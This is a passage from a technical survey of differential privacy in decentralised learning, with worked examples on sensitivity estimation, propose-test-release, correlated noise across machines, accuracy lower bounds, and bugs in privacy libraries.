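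Suppose the hospital releases the median of the 1,001 evenly spaced stays and splits ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 equally between the test and the release. The threshold is then about 23. If the hospital proposes b = 3 days, the distance is 30 and the test passes about 98% of the time. The Gaussian noise then has a standard deviation of 22 days, less than half the 49 days under smooth sensitivity. If the hospital proposes b = 2 days, the distance is 20 and the test passes 11% of the time.

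Repeating the test in every round raises the threshold for passing it. Suppose a machine runs 100 tests with a total ε of 0.5 and a total probability of 0.000005 that any test passes by mistake. If it uses Laplace noise and adds up the ε values, the threshold rises to more than 3,200 replaced records, which is impossible for a machine with 1,001. *Propose, Test, Release* (2020) also allows Gaussian noise, whose privacy losses add up as squares. This lowers the threshold to about 390, still a large share of the records. *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) provides the privacy accounting for rounds that use random subsets of the data.

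The distance can also be hard to compute. *Adaptive Private-K-Selection with Adaptive K and Application to Multi-label PATE* (2022) identifies calculating local sensitivity as the usual bottleneck. Its method selects the options with the most votes, so it can use the gap between vote counts instead. *Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component* uses a lower bound on the distance, which keeps the guarantee but makes the test fail more often. In decentralised learning, a machine that fails the test can resend its previous noisy message, which causes no further privacy loss.

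### A stability test for each machine

The method of Cen and colleagues replaces this distance with a score that is easy to calculate. For each of its B blocks of records, a machine counts how many of the B blocks' projectors lie within a distance R/8 of that block's own. The score is the average of these counts. It can be at most B, and replacing one record changes it by at most 2. If the score is at least 7B/8, replacing one record can move the combined projector by at most 4R/B.

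The machine adds Laplace noise of scale 4/ε to the score, and goes ahead only if the result is at least

7B/8 + 2 + (4/ε) · ln(2/δ).

The test uses ε/2. The Gaussian noise in the release uses the other ε/2 and δ/2, and the remaining δ/2 covers the chance that the test passes when it should fail. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private for every dataset and every replacement record, provided there are at least eight blocks and ε and δ are both below 1.

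The simulations used δ = 0.2, which would allow a machine to publish its whole dataset one time in five. A realistic δ makes the test much harder to pass. At ε = 0.6, a machine with 2,000 records in blocks of four has a maximum score of 500. The threshold is about 455 at δ = 0.2 but about 521 at δ = 0.00001, so at the smaller δ the test passes at most 2% of the time even if all the blocks agree. With 8,000 records, the maximum score is 2,000 and the threshold is about 1,833, so the test is practical again.

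### Estimating the scale with part of the budget

A machine can also release a noisy estimate of its noise scale and count the release against its privacy budget. Smooth sensitivity S suits this because ln S changes by at most β between neighbours. The machine adds Laplace noise of scale β/ε₁ to ln S, then adds a safety margin of (β/ε₁) · ln(1/(2δ₁)). The exponential of the result is at least S, except with probability δ₁.

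The machine publishes this number and uses it as the sensitivity when it adds Gaussian noise to its message. The transcript now determines the noise scale, so the ordinary Gaussian calculation applies, and the total guarantee is again (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). For the median of the 1,001 stays, with the budget split equally and β = 0.042, the published bound is typically 2.4 days. The noise has a standard deviation of about 18 days, which is smaller than with either of the other Gaussian methods.

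If the published estimate is not an upper bound on the sensitivity, the machine must either enforce it as a bound, by clipping to a noisy quantile, or test whether it holds, as Cen and colleagues do. The radius R in their method should match the typical distance between projectors, which depends on unknown features of the data. To choose R, each machine sets aside half its records and tries a public list of distances, each double the previous one. It adds noise once to the threshold and separately to the score at each distance, then picks the first distance whose noisy score passes the noisy threshold.

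This search reveals only which distance passed first, so it is ε-private no matter how many distances are on the list. The machine then runs the main method on the other half of its records. Each record is in only one half, so the complete message is (ε, δ)-private rather than (2ε, δ)-private. An inaccurate R does not weaken the guarantee. If R is too small, the stability test usually fails, and if it is too large, the machine adds more noise than necessary. Cen and colleagues also try a version that calculates R directly from the raw data, but only as a benchmark because it has no privacy guarantee.

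### Sampling the sensitivity

Rubinstein and Aldà (2017), in *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling*, estimate the sensitivity by running the function on simulated data, so they need no formula for it. The result is random differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that Hall and colleagues introduced in 2012. The (ε, δ) inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − γ for a random pair of neighbouring datasets, whose records all come from a distribution P. The sampler works as follows:

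1. Draw n + 1 records from P. Compute the function on the first n, then replace the nth record with the last one and compute it again. Record the distance between the two results.
2. Repeat this m times and sort the distances.
3. Use the kth smallest distance as the sensitivity.

The theorem in Rubinstein and Aldà requires

m ≥ ln(1/ρ) / (2(γ − ρ)²),

k ≥ m · (1 − γ + ρ + √(ln(1/ρ)/(2m))),

where ρ is any number between 0 and the smaller of γ and ½. For γ = 0.05, the best ρ is about 0.004, which gives m = 1,305. The rule then takes the largest of the 1,305 distances. For γ = 0.01, m is about 42,000, and for γ = 0.00001 it is about 80 billion.

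A simpler argument needs far fewer samples. The theorem's probability averages over the sampler's draws, and a new distance is equally likely to have any rank among m + 1 independent draws. It therefore exceeds the largest of the other m with probability at most 1/(m + 1), so 19 samples are enough for γ = 0.05 and 99,999 for γ = 0.00001.

In one experiment, Rubinstein and Aldà trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on 1,000 simulated records. The sampled sensitivity was around 0.01, while the proved bound was at least about 20. Noise scaled to the sampled value would be about 2,000 times smaller than noise scaled to the bound.

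They also give an example in which the true sensitivity is infinite. A bank publishes the average time until its customers default, and these times follow an exponential distribution. With 1,000 customers, a mean of five years and γ = 0.05, the sensitivity estimate is 0.015 years. Replacing a customer who defaulted after 5 years with one who defaulted after 60 changes the average by 0.055 years. For that replacement, Laplace noise calibrated for ε = 1 gives an actual ε of about 3.7. Such customers are very rare under the assumed distribution, so their weaker protection barely affects whether the guarantee holds.

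The guarantee depends on choosing the right P. The machine cannot resample its private records, because the estimate would reveal something about them. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between distributions) between the true distribution and P is τ, γ rises by up to √((n + 1)τ/2). For 1,000 records and τ = 0.00001, γ can rise from 0.05 to 0.12. Two Gaussians with equal variance have a divergence of 0.00001 when their means are about 0.0045 standard deviations apart.

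Burchard, Daoud and Dotterrer (2020), in *Empirical Differential Privacy*, object that a suitable P is often too hard to find. They instead use a set of real databases and count the natural variation between them as part of the protection. This approach does not suit training over many rounds, because privacy losses no longer add up predictably. In their example, a sum over everyone and a sum over everyone except one person may each look private, but subtracting one from the other reveals that person's value.

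### Why a small probability over the data is not a δ

In the privacy guarantee, δ is a probability over the algorithm's own noise, and it must hold for every fixed pair of neighbouring datasets. If a sensitivity bound fails for only one dataset in a million, adding 0.000001 to δ does not account for the failure, because that figure describes how often such a dataset occurs. For a person in that dataset, the noise may be too small every time the algorithm runs.

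Suppose a hospital assumes that a blood measurement follows a Gaussian distribution, and publishes a patient's value only if it lies more than six standard deviations from the mean. A patient seven standard deviations from the mean is certain to have their value published, so the true δ is 1. If the Gaussian assumption is correct, the probability that any of 1,000 patients has their value published is about 0.000002. Adding that probability to δ would make the procedure appear to satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

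Propose-test-release can include its probability of failure in δ because the failures come from the Laplace noise it adds. For any dataset, an unsafe bound passes the test with probability at most δ₁. The same applies to the safety margin on a published noise scale.

Cen and colleagues criticise earlier methods on the basis of this distinction, because those methods' sensitivity bounds hold only with high probability. The weaker guarantee can improve accuracy when records are few. In simulations with 2,000 records per machine, one of the earlier methods had an average error of 0.44, compared with 1.41 for Cen and colleagues' method with ideal settings. At 8,000 records per machine, the errors were 0.12 and 0.11. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

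### The privacy of an individual record

Differential privacy must hold for even the worst pair of neighbouring datasets, but most real records are far from the worst case. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) measures how much training reveals about one record x in one dataset. Its per-instance guarantee bounds the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the outputs of training with x and without it. The bound must hold in both directions, but only for that pair of datasets.

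In ordinary private training, a record changes the sum of clipped gradients by the length of its own clipped gradient, which can be much smaller than the clipping bound C. If C = 1 and the length of a record's gradient never exceeds 0.1 in any possible run, its total μ is a tenth of the worst case. A run with ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 then has a per-instance ε of about 0.08 for that record.

The actual length of a record's gradient depends on the current model, which is random because of the noise. A few unlikely models may give the record a long gradient, so the worst case over all possible models can still be high. Thudi and colleagues prove a composition theorem that gives such models less weight by averaging over the models that training reaches. They estimate these averages by repeating training several times.

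Thudi and colleagues applied the analysis to image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, mostly with a worst-case guarantee of ε = 10. Many images had much stronger protection than the worst case, and for some the per-instance ε was more than ten times smaller. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training. Correctly classified images were better protected on average than misclassified ones, probably because the model fits them well and their gradients are short. In the first few steps, however, the new bound was worse than the standard one.

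These results explain why attacks on real models often perform worse than the guarantee permits, but they do not justify adding less noise. If the machine cut its noise tenfold because most gradients have length 0.1, a record with a gradient of length 1 would have ten times the assumed sensitivity, and its ε would be about 14 instead of 1. Such a record is likely to be unusual or misclassified, and an attacker can already recognise records like that more easily than most.

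The per-instance values are also computed from private data. Thudi and colleagues warn that a machine can leak information if it uses these values to change the training, for example by removing the least private records and retraining. To keep the full guarantee, the machine would need to bound how much one record can change all the values, and how much the values can change the training.

Feldman and Zrnic developed a valid way to use individual losses, which works like the privacy filters described earlier but tracks each record's total separately. The noise stays the same, and the machine stops using a record before its total would exceed the limit. This decision depends only on that record and the transcript, so changing one record does not affect which others remain. With C = 1 and no subsampling, a record with gradients of length 0.1 uses a hundredth as much of its μ² limit per round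 as one with gradients of length 1, so it can take part in 100 times as many rounds. However, the records with the longest gradients gradually drop out of training.

### Methods and their guarantees

The table compares the guarantees for a machine's messages when one record changes. If a method runs for many rounds, the privacy accounting must cover all of them.

| Method | Guarantee | What the guarantee requires |
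|---|---|---|
| Noise scaled to local sensitivity or raw gradient length | None in general | Fails even if the estimate is never too small |
| Broadcast estimate of Zhou and colleagues | None for a record | Concerns the distance between machines |
| Clipping to a bound fixed in advance | (ε, δ) for all datasets | Noise scaled for the chosen definition of neighbours |
| Clipping to a noisy quantile | (ε, δ) for all datasets | The accounting includes the noisy counts |
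| Smooth sensitivity | (ε, δ) for all datasets, with δ = 0 for some heavy-tailed noise | A valid smooth upper bound and a permitted noise distribution |
| Propose-test-release | (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) for all datasets | The exact distance to an unsafe dataset, or a suitable lower bound on it |
| Published upper bound on smooth sensitivity | (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) for all datasets | A valid smooth upper bound and a safety margin |
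| Private scale search with a stability test | (ε, δ) for all datasets | Separate records for the search and the release |
| Sensitivity sampling | (ε, δ) with probability 1 − γ over random pairs | Records that follow the distribution P |
| High-probability sensitivity bound | (ε, δ) for most datasets from the assumed model | A replacement record from the same distribution |
| Per-instance analysis | A bound for one record in one dataset | Training that does not depend on the results |

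## How much accuracy does a given privacy budget cost?

When every machine adds its own noise, the noise in a network-wide average is √m times as large as with a trusted server, where m is the number of machines. This may or may not matter, because noise is only one of several sources of error in the final model. Machines can add much less noise if they only need to protect against some weaker adversaries, and they can correlate their noise so that most of it cancels.

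### Sources of error

Sampling error arises because the records are only a sample of the population. It is present even without privacy protection, and it falls with the square root of the total number of records. Privacy noise also shrinks with more records or more machines.

Averaging across more participants does not reduce clipping bias. In the earlier hospital example, clipping at C = 1 lowered the estimated mean stay by 1.75 days. If 20 identical hospitals trained together, the bias would still be 1.75 days, but averaging would reduce the noise at C = 10 from 0.17 days to 0.04. A larger network can therefore tolerate the noise from a larger clipping bound.

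The fourth source of error is incomplete averaging. Machines that communicate only with their neighbours end each round with somewhat different models, especially in sparse networks. Test accuracies such as those reported for Dyn-D²P combine all four errors in one number.

Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues (2024), in *The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning*, prove a bound that separates some of them. It covers smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is weaker than strong convexity. After T rounds, the largest term in the bound is proportional to

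(s² + dσ²)/(mT).

Here s² is the variance from computing gradients on randomly chosen records, d is the number of parameters, and σ² is the variance of each machine's independent noise per parameter. The terms for incomplete averaging are larger on sparse networks but shrink faster, roughly as 1/T².

If σ² were fixed, all of these terms would vanish as T grows. But a fixed total privacy budget forces σ² to grow in proportion to T, so the privacy term levels off at a value that more rounds cannot reduce. The bound leaves out sampling error, because it covers only the loss on the machines' own records, and clipping bias, because it assumes that no gradient is longer than C.

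### One release from 20 machines

Suppose 20 machines each hold 1,000 records, which are vectors of length at most 1, and the goal is to estimate the average of all 20,000. Each machine releases its own average once, with a guarantee of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 under replacement. The sensitivity is 0.002 and the noise multiplier is 3.73, so each machine adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0075 per coordinate. Averaging the 20 noisy releases divides that standard deviation by √20.

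| Who adds the noise | Sensitivity | Noise added to each message | Noise in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted server | 0.0001 | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |
| Each machine | 0.002 | 0.0075 | 0.0017 |
| Each person | 2 | 7.5 | 0.053 |

The last row shows the older local model, in which 20,000 people each send one noisy record. Sabater and colleagues give the general rule that when n participants have one value each, the mean squared error from local noise is n times larger than with a trusted server.

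The length of the noise grows with √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a machine's vectors. The average of 20,000 independent records also has sampling error, but its typical distance from the population mean is at most 0.0071 for any d, because each record has length at most 1. Noise added by the machines reaches that length at about 18 coordinates, and noise added by a trusted server reaches it at about 360.

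For records of length at most C and a noise multiplier κ, the noise in the average has a typical length of

2Cκ√d/(n√m),

where n is the number of records per machine. The multiplier is roughly proportional to 1/ε in the usual range, and to √T if the budget covers T rounds. Doubling the records on each machine halves the noise, but doubling the number of machines reduces it by only 29%. If the same 20,000 records were spread over 200 machines, the standard deviation per coordinate would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0053.

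Overestimating the sensitivity makes the average much less accurate. If each machine uses 0.004 instead of 0.002, the noise variance quadruples and the standard deviation in the average rises to 0.0033. Bringing it back down would take 80 machines instead of 20, or 2,000 records per machine. The extra noise strengthens privacy, lowering the actual ε to about 0.47, but the target was only ε = 1.

These figures assume that the network averages the messages completely. Suppose the 20 machines form a ring, and each gives weight 1/3 to its own value and to each neighbour's. After one averaging step, the noise on each machine has a standard deviation of 0.0043. This falls to 0.0025 after ten steps and 0.0017 after 50. Differences between the machines' data can take longer to disappear. The slowest-fading pattern of differences is still 72% of its original size after ten steps and 19% after 50.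 The extra steps require more communication but use no privacy budget, because they are post-processing.

### More rounds

Repetition alone does not reduce accuracy. If the machines release the same average 100 times within the same total budget, each release needs ten times as much noise, but anyone can average the 100 results to get back to a standard deviation of 0.0017.

Training is different because each round starts from the previous noisy result. Suppose the 20 machines estimate the same mean by gradient descent, with loss ½‖w − x‖² and step size 0.1. Replacing one record changes a machine's average gradient by at most 0.002, whatever the value of w. The table assumes complete averaging in every round and a total privacy budget of ε = 1 for each machine.

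| Rounds | Share of the starting error that remains | Standard deviation from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 0.0017 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.0027 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.0038 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 0.012 |

Training must run long enough for the model to converge, but further rounds only add noise. Setting the step size proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds, would stop the noise from growing because the final model would average over more rounds.

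### Lower bounds with one record per participant

A better algorithm might lose less accuracy, so it is useful to know the smallest loss that any private algorithm can achieve. Joseph and colleagues answer this for n people who each hold one draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s. They prove that no locally private protocol can reliably estimate the mean with an error much smaller than

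s/(ε√n).

Without privacy, the standard error is s/√n. Local privacy multiplies this by a factor of order 1/ε, however many people take part. With a trusted curator, the additional error falls roughly as s/(εn), which is about √n times smaller than under local privacy and soon becomes negligible next to the sampling error as n grows.

Joseph and colleagues also give a protocol that reaches this limit when s is known. Half of the people first answer coarse questions about the size of their value through randomised response. Their combined answers locate the mean to within a few standard deviations. Each person in the other half then reports only whether their value is above or below this rough estimate, again with some probability of a false answer. The share of "above" answers shows how far the rough estimate is from the mean. At ε = 1, if the rough estimate is close, I calculate a standard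 error about 3.8 times that of the ordinary sample mean, so the protocol needs about 15 times as many people for the same accuracy.

### Lower bounds with many records per machine

The limit is lower when each machine can combine many records before adding noise. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, study this case, with ε covering a machine's whole transcript. For convex losses and machines whose data come from the same distribution, the smallest achievable excess loss is, up to constants and logarithms,

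1/√(nm) + √d/(εn√m).

The first term is sampling error and the second is the error added by the privacy noise. A trusted server reduces the second term to √d/(εnm). If every person adds their own noise, it rises to √d/(ε√(nm)). In the worked example, these formulas give the same ratios as the table. The second term is √20 (about 4.5) times as large when each machine adds noise as when a trusted server does, and √1,000 (about 32) times as large when each person adds noise as when each machine does.

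The proof of the lower bound starts from any private algorithm and adds a hypothetical step that shuffles the records among the machines in each round. If all records come from the same distribution, shuffling does not change the expected accuracy, but it makes the final result more private because an observer no longer knows which machine holds a given record. Lowy and Razaviyayn show that the central privacy parameter falls to about ε/√m. A known lower bound for a trusted server then applies with this smaller ε, which produces the extra factor of √m. The argument covers almost all algorithms in use, including any whose privacy accounting relies on the standard composition theorems.

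The sampling term dominates when d is below about ε²n, which Lowy and Razaviyayn call "privacy for free". For ε = 1 and n = 1,000, this suggests that privacy reduces accuracy by almost nothing for models with up to 1,000 parameters. However, the omitted factors matter a great deal. In the worked example, the two errors were already equal at 18 coordinates. The number of machines does not affect the threshold, because adding machines reduces both errors equally.

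Machines often hold different kinds of data, and the 2021 algorithms had a worse guarantee in that case for general convex losses. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reaches the rate above however much the datasets differ. It works in phases, each of which uses a fresh, smaller batch of records and penalises the model more heavily for moving away from the previous phase's answer.

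It also needs much less communication. For smooth losses with about as many parameters as records per machine, the number of rounds grows as (nm)^(1/4) instead of nm. With 20,000 records in total, that is about 12 rounds instead of 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

These results assume convex losses. Allouah and colleagues note that lower bounds are unknown for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, so a large drop in accuracy in that setting might still be due to the algorithm.

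### The quantile regression rate

Xiao and colleagues give an error rate for their private quantile regression on feature-split data. With q features on each machine, the distance between a machine's estimated coefficients and the true ones is of order

√((q + log n)/n) + √(q log(1/δ) log n/(nε²)).

The first term is the rate without privacy noise, and the second comes from the noise. Their "optimal privacy combination" is the largest amount of noise that leaves the overall rate unchanged. To find it, require the second term to be no larger than the first. After squaring and cancelling n, this gives

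log(1/δ)/ε² ≤ (q + log n)/(q log n) = 1/q + 1/log n.

For q = 4 and n = 20,000, the right side is 0.351, so at δ = 0.00001, ε must be at least 5.7. If the unknown constants are both 1, the noise term at ε = 1 is 0.15 and the sampling term is 0.026.

"Optimal" therefore means the most privacy available without changing the rate, which may still be very little. More data do not reduce the required ε, which rises slightly, to 6.1, with 20 million records instead of 20,000. Additional records never make the noise negligible compared with the sampling error, because both error terms shrink as 1/√n. They do so because the message has a separate entry for each person, as in the older local model. When a machine sends an average gradient instead, the noise term falls as 1/n and eventually drops below the sampling error at any fixed ε.

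The bound can also grow by any constant factor without changing the rate. If the noise term equals the sampling term, the bound doubles, and reversing this takes about four times as many records. The ε in the formula covers only one round, but the algorithm runs for about log n rounds. Making ε cover the whole run would increase the noise term by a further factor of about √(log n). The earlier problem with the privacy theorem also remains, because the noise still covers too few directions.

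### An adversary who reads one machine's messages

Local differential privacy requires this much noise because it assumes the adversary reads every message. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2025) instead considers an observer who reads only one machine's noisy messages for T rounds.

In the earlier example of three machines in a line, suppose the observer reads the first machine's messages and the target record is on the middle machine. Each machine adds noise of variance σ² in every round, and the record can change its machine's contribution by 1. The first message contains nothing from the middle machine. The second contains one third of the middle machine's first contribution, one third of the noise added to that contribution, and new noise from the first machine. It also contains two thirds of the first message, which the observer can subtract. The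 record can change what remains by 1/3, and the noise in it has variance (1/9 + 1)σ². This gives the observer the same evidence as a Gaussian release with noise of standard deviation σ and a squared sensitivity of (1/9)/(10/9) = 0.1. If the observer could read both of the middle machine's contributions, each covered only by its own noise, the squared sensitivity would be 2.

The same approach works for any number of rounds. Everything the observer reads is a linear combination of contributions and Gaussian noise, so the whole run is equivalent to one Gaussian release. The record may push its machine's contribution up in some rounds and down in others, and the worst case is the pattern of ups and downs that is easiest to detect. The squared sensitivity is therefore

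max cᵀMc,

where c is a list of T entries, each either 1 or −1, and the matrix M depends only on the mixing matrix, the two machines and T. This is a binary quadratic problem. There are 2^T possible patterns, and finding the best one is NP-hard for general matrices of this type.

Local accounting gives a squared sensitivity of T when every message is visible, compared with T/m when a trusted aggregator releases only the average. Koskela and Kulkarni derive a condition under which the squared sensitivity for the single-machine observer is T/m plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the run.

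Checking the condition means considering a contribution that rises and falls at a regular frequency, and comparing how strongly each machine's noise at that frequency reaches the observed machine. The condition holds if the target machine supplies no more than 1/m of this noise at any frequency. The target's data and noise travel along the same routes, so a small share of the noise means its data are well hidden too. At frequency zero, where the contribution is constant, every machine's share is exactly 1/m. The condition can fail at higher frequencies because faster changes may fade before they spread across the network.

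By my calculation, the condition holds for every pair of machines in the line of three. On a ring of 20 with equal weights of 1/3, it fails for pairs up to three links apart, and on a ring of 100 it fails for pairs up to 16 links apart. Koskela and Kulkarni also tested random networks of 50 machines. Once these were connected well enough, no sampled pair violated the condition.

When the condition fails, numerical bounds can still give a useful guarantee. Any pattern c gives a lower bound, which a computer can improve by flipping signs one at a time. For an upper bound, Koskela and Kulkarni replace the problem with a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. The two bounds agreed to within a few percent on the networks they tested, which included a ring of 50 nodes and a 10 × 10 grid. Bellet and colleagues' accounting corresponds to summing the absolute values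 of all entries of M, which can overstate the sensitivity when some entries are negative.

To match a trusted aggregator, each of 20 machines can cut its noise by a factor of √20. In the worked example, this would reduce the noise in the average from 0.0017 to 0.00037. But if the noise gives ε = 1 against the single-machine observer, it gives an ε of about 5.4 against someone who reads all of the target machine's messages.

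Even an ordinary neighbour has more information than this observer, because the neighbour receives the target's messages directly. In the first round, only the target's own noise protects those messages, exactly as under local differential privacy. The method can be extended to several observed machines or to known noise, but the condition for matching an aggregator applies only when one machine is observed.

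Koskela and Kulkarni acknowledge that the formal guarantee does not cover decentralised gradient descent. The guarantee allows a machine's contribution to depend only on its data and on the messages the observer has read, but the gradient also depends on the machine's current model, which the observer has not seen. Their accuracy results for training therefore describe what the lower noise level would achieve if the guarantee could be extended. In a test with 50 machines classifying handwritten digits, a sparse network almost matched centralised training at ε = 2 but fell short at ε = 0.3.

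### Noise that cancels between machines

Machines can also add a lot of noise that mostly cancels when their messages are averaged. In DECOR, Allouah and colleagues' method, each pair of neighbours shares a secret random seed. In every round, both use the seed to generate the same Gaussian vector, then one adds it to its message and the other subtracts it from its own. Each machine also adds a small amount of independent noise.

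The independent noise is necessary because, if all the noise cancelled, an adversary who knew every other record could subtract their contributions from the exact average and learn about the remaining one.

In the worked example, suppose all 20 machines are linked to each other, and an outside eavesdropper reads every message but does not know the seeds. Each machine could add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.00175, plus a separate noise term for each of the other 19 machines, shared with that machine and with a standard deviation of 0.0054. Each message then contains about three times as much noise as under local differential privacy, and the guarantee against the eavesdropper is still ε = 1. The shared noise cancels in the average, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.00039, close to the 0.00037 achieved with a trusted server.

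In sparse networks, one averaging step cancels only part of the shared noise. Allouah and colleagues prove that the remainder slows training but does not affect the largest term in their error bound. When 16 machines trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits at the strictest privacy level, accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower with local noise than with a trusted server. DECOR's accuracy was within one point of the trusted server's, even when the machines were connected in a ring.

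This protection depends on the seeds staying secret. If all the other machines pool their seeds, they can subtract the shared noise, and ε in the worked example rises to about 5.1. A single curious machine can do the same to a neighbour that has no other links. Allouah and colleagues therefore require the network to stay connected if any one machine is removed.

Rodio, Chen and Larsson (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise*, extend the idea to machines that are not neighbours. They show that privacy noise adds η² · Tr(WRWᵀ) to the expected squared size of each step, where η is the step size, W is the mixing matrix, R is the covariance matrix of the machines' noise, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Their algorithm chooses R to minimise this quantity for a given privacy level. The advantage over DECOR is greatest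 in weakly connected networks, where few machines are neighbours. However, in the basic version all machines share one seed, so each can reproduce the others' noise, and the main analysis covers only outside eavesdroppers.

Cancellation also fails when a machine disconnects, because the noise its partners added to offset its own then stays in the average. In the example with 20 machines, one dropout raises the noise in the average from 0.00039 to 0.0013. Two dropouts raise it to 0.0018, slightly more than if every remaining machine had used independent local noise.

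Sabater and colleagues reduce this risk by letting each machine cancel its own noise. Each machine adds a little permanent noise to its private value, splits the result into random parts that sum to it, and adds one part to the network's running average in each round. Because the value enters gradually, the temporary noise can be smaller, and a machine that drops out leaves less of it behind. But the adversary must not see all the messages, and the method can fail if the machines never change neighbours and the adversary continually observes at least two honest ones.

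### Noise that cancels over time

A machine can also correlate its noise across rounds when the adversary reads the complete transcript. Suppose the final model depends on the sum of two messages, and each record affects only one of them. Adding independent noise of variance 1 in each round gives the sum a noise variance of 2. If the machine also subtracts half of the first round's noise in the second round, the variance falls to 1.25.

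The second message now gives the observer some information about the noise in the first, which multiplies the sensitivity by √1.25. Increasing the noise to compensate brings the variance to 1.56, still 22% less than with independent noise. If the same record can affect both messages in the same direction, the variance rises to 4.06, slightly more than the 4 for independent noise at the same privacy level.

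Bellet and colleagues use this approach in MAFALDA-SGD, an algorithm that chooses the correlations to suit the mixing matrix and the rounds in which each record takes part. The machines share no secrets, and each one's noise is independent of the others', so the guarantee is ordinary local differential privacy. They tested it on house prices, with machines linked like 148 users in a Facebook friendship network and each record used once every 19 rounds. The method reduced the test loss by an average of 31% at a fixed privacy budget, and reached a given loss with half the ε. A simpler scheme that subtracts each round's noise in full in the next round did much worse than independent noise.

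## How can an underestimated sensitivity be detected?

A machine that underestimates its sensitivity adds too little noise, which usually makes the model more accurate. The code raises no error, and the accounting program still prints the intended ε because it works from the assumed Δ. An overestimate shows up as poor accuracy, but the only hint of an underestimate may be accuracy that looks too good. The faulty code that Tramèr and colleagues examined reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at a stated ε of 0.21, far higher than earlier methods.

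Developers therefore have to look for the error deliberately. They can measure inside the program how much one record changes the message, or they can attack the outputs and see how much they can infer about the data.

### Replaying a run with one record changed

The direct check works as follows for one machine:

1. Run the training once. Save the random seed, every incoming message, every noisy outgoing message, and the Δ assumed in each round.
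2. Copy the dataset and replace one record with an extreme one that the rules allow.
3. Run the training again on the copy, with the same seed and the same incoming messages. In each round, compute the new message without noise and measure its distance from the original noise-free message. Then discard it and continue from the noisy message saved in the first run.
4. Compare the distance with the assumed Δ in every round.

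The third step keeps the transcript fixed, as composition requires. The replay does not overwrite hidden state, such as a noise-free copy of the parameters that the program keeps, so the measured distance includes any difference that has built up there.

In the earlier hospital example, the noise was scaled to the longest gradient in the batch. A replay that adds the 60-day patient would show a change of 20, although the assumed sensitivity was 8. It would also show that the noise scale changes, which is a second violation.

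The check has to cover both early and late rounds, because an estimate tied to the gradient's length, like the one for quantile regression, may become too small only late in training. Comparing distances would still not detect that method's other fault, which is that it adds noise in too few directions. The plots by Zhou and colleagues are not such a check, because they measured the distance between machines.

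A single distance above Δ shows that the bound is too low, because Δ is supposed to be the maximum over all neighbouring datasets. Passing a thousand tests shows only that the bound holds for those thousand pairs. For example, IBM's diffprivlib library needed the square of a feature's largest possible absolute value, but its code used the lower limit twice and ignored the upper one. Tests with a feature between −10 and 5 would always pass, because the code gives the correct answer, 100. For a feature between 0 and 10, the answer should also be 100, but the code gives zero and adds no noise.

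Tramèr and colleagues suggest an even simpler test, which needs no second dataset. If removing one record moves the gradient sum or average by at most s, then removing all B records in the batch one by one moves it by at most B · s. An empty batch has a gradient of zero, so the full batch's gradient can be no longer than B · s, but the faulty code produced a longer one.

### Errors in published libraries

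*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) turns the replay into a testing tool called Re:cord-play. The tool records the inputs and outputs of every step that adds noise, then returns the recorded outputs when the program runs again on a neighbouring dataset. If anything outside those steps still differs between the two runs, such as a noise scale or the number of rounds, it must have come directly from private data. A second version also tests the noise steps by running each one many times on the inputs from both runs.

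The tests used small synthetic datasets, typically about 200 records, and extreme replacements such as numbers near the largest a computer can store. Synthetic data are also safer, because if a machine adjusts its Δ after testing its real records, the noise depends on those records.

Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. Several of them involved sensitivity:

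- SmartNoise limited extreme values in a copy of the data, but then computed a covariance matrix from the original. One outlier could change the result by any amount.
- Private-PGM used a score equal to the difference between two errors. Each error can change by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The library used a smaller number, although the original research code had the right one.
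- Opacus, a library for training neural networks, calculated its expected batch size from the exact number of records. Under add/remove, that number is private. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

The audit found no violations in the parts of OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP and Google's library that it covered. It stopped at the first error in each implementation, so 13 is a minimum.

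Cebere and colleagues have not extended the tool to distributed systems, where it would have to synchronise random numbers across many processes. Local differential privacy makes the task easier, because a developer can replay one machine at a time and read its neighbours' messages from a file.

### When computer arithmetic changes the sensitivity

Correct mathematics and correct code can still give the wrong sensitivity, because computers round the results of arithmetic. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues found this problem in the sums computed by nearly every differential privacy library they studied (*Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, 2022).

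A common 32-bit number format stores about seven significant decimal digits, so the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers grow. Suppose a computer adds up 1,025 numbers, each either 16,778,240 or 16,778,242. Replacing one number should change the sum by at most 2. The first 1,024 copies of the smaller number add up exactly, to about 17 billion. At that size, storable numbers are 2,048 apart. Adding the smaller number once more gives a total exactly halfway between two storable numbers, and the computer rounds it down. Adding the larger number instead gives a total just above halfway, and the computer rounds it up. The two sums differ by 2,048, which is 1,024 times the sensitivity the noise was meant to cover.

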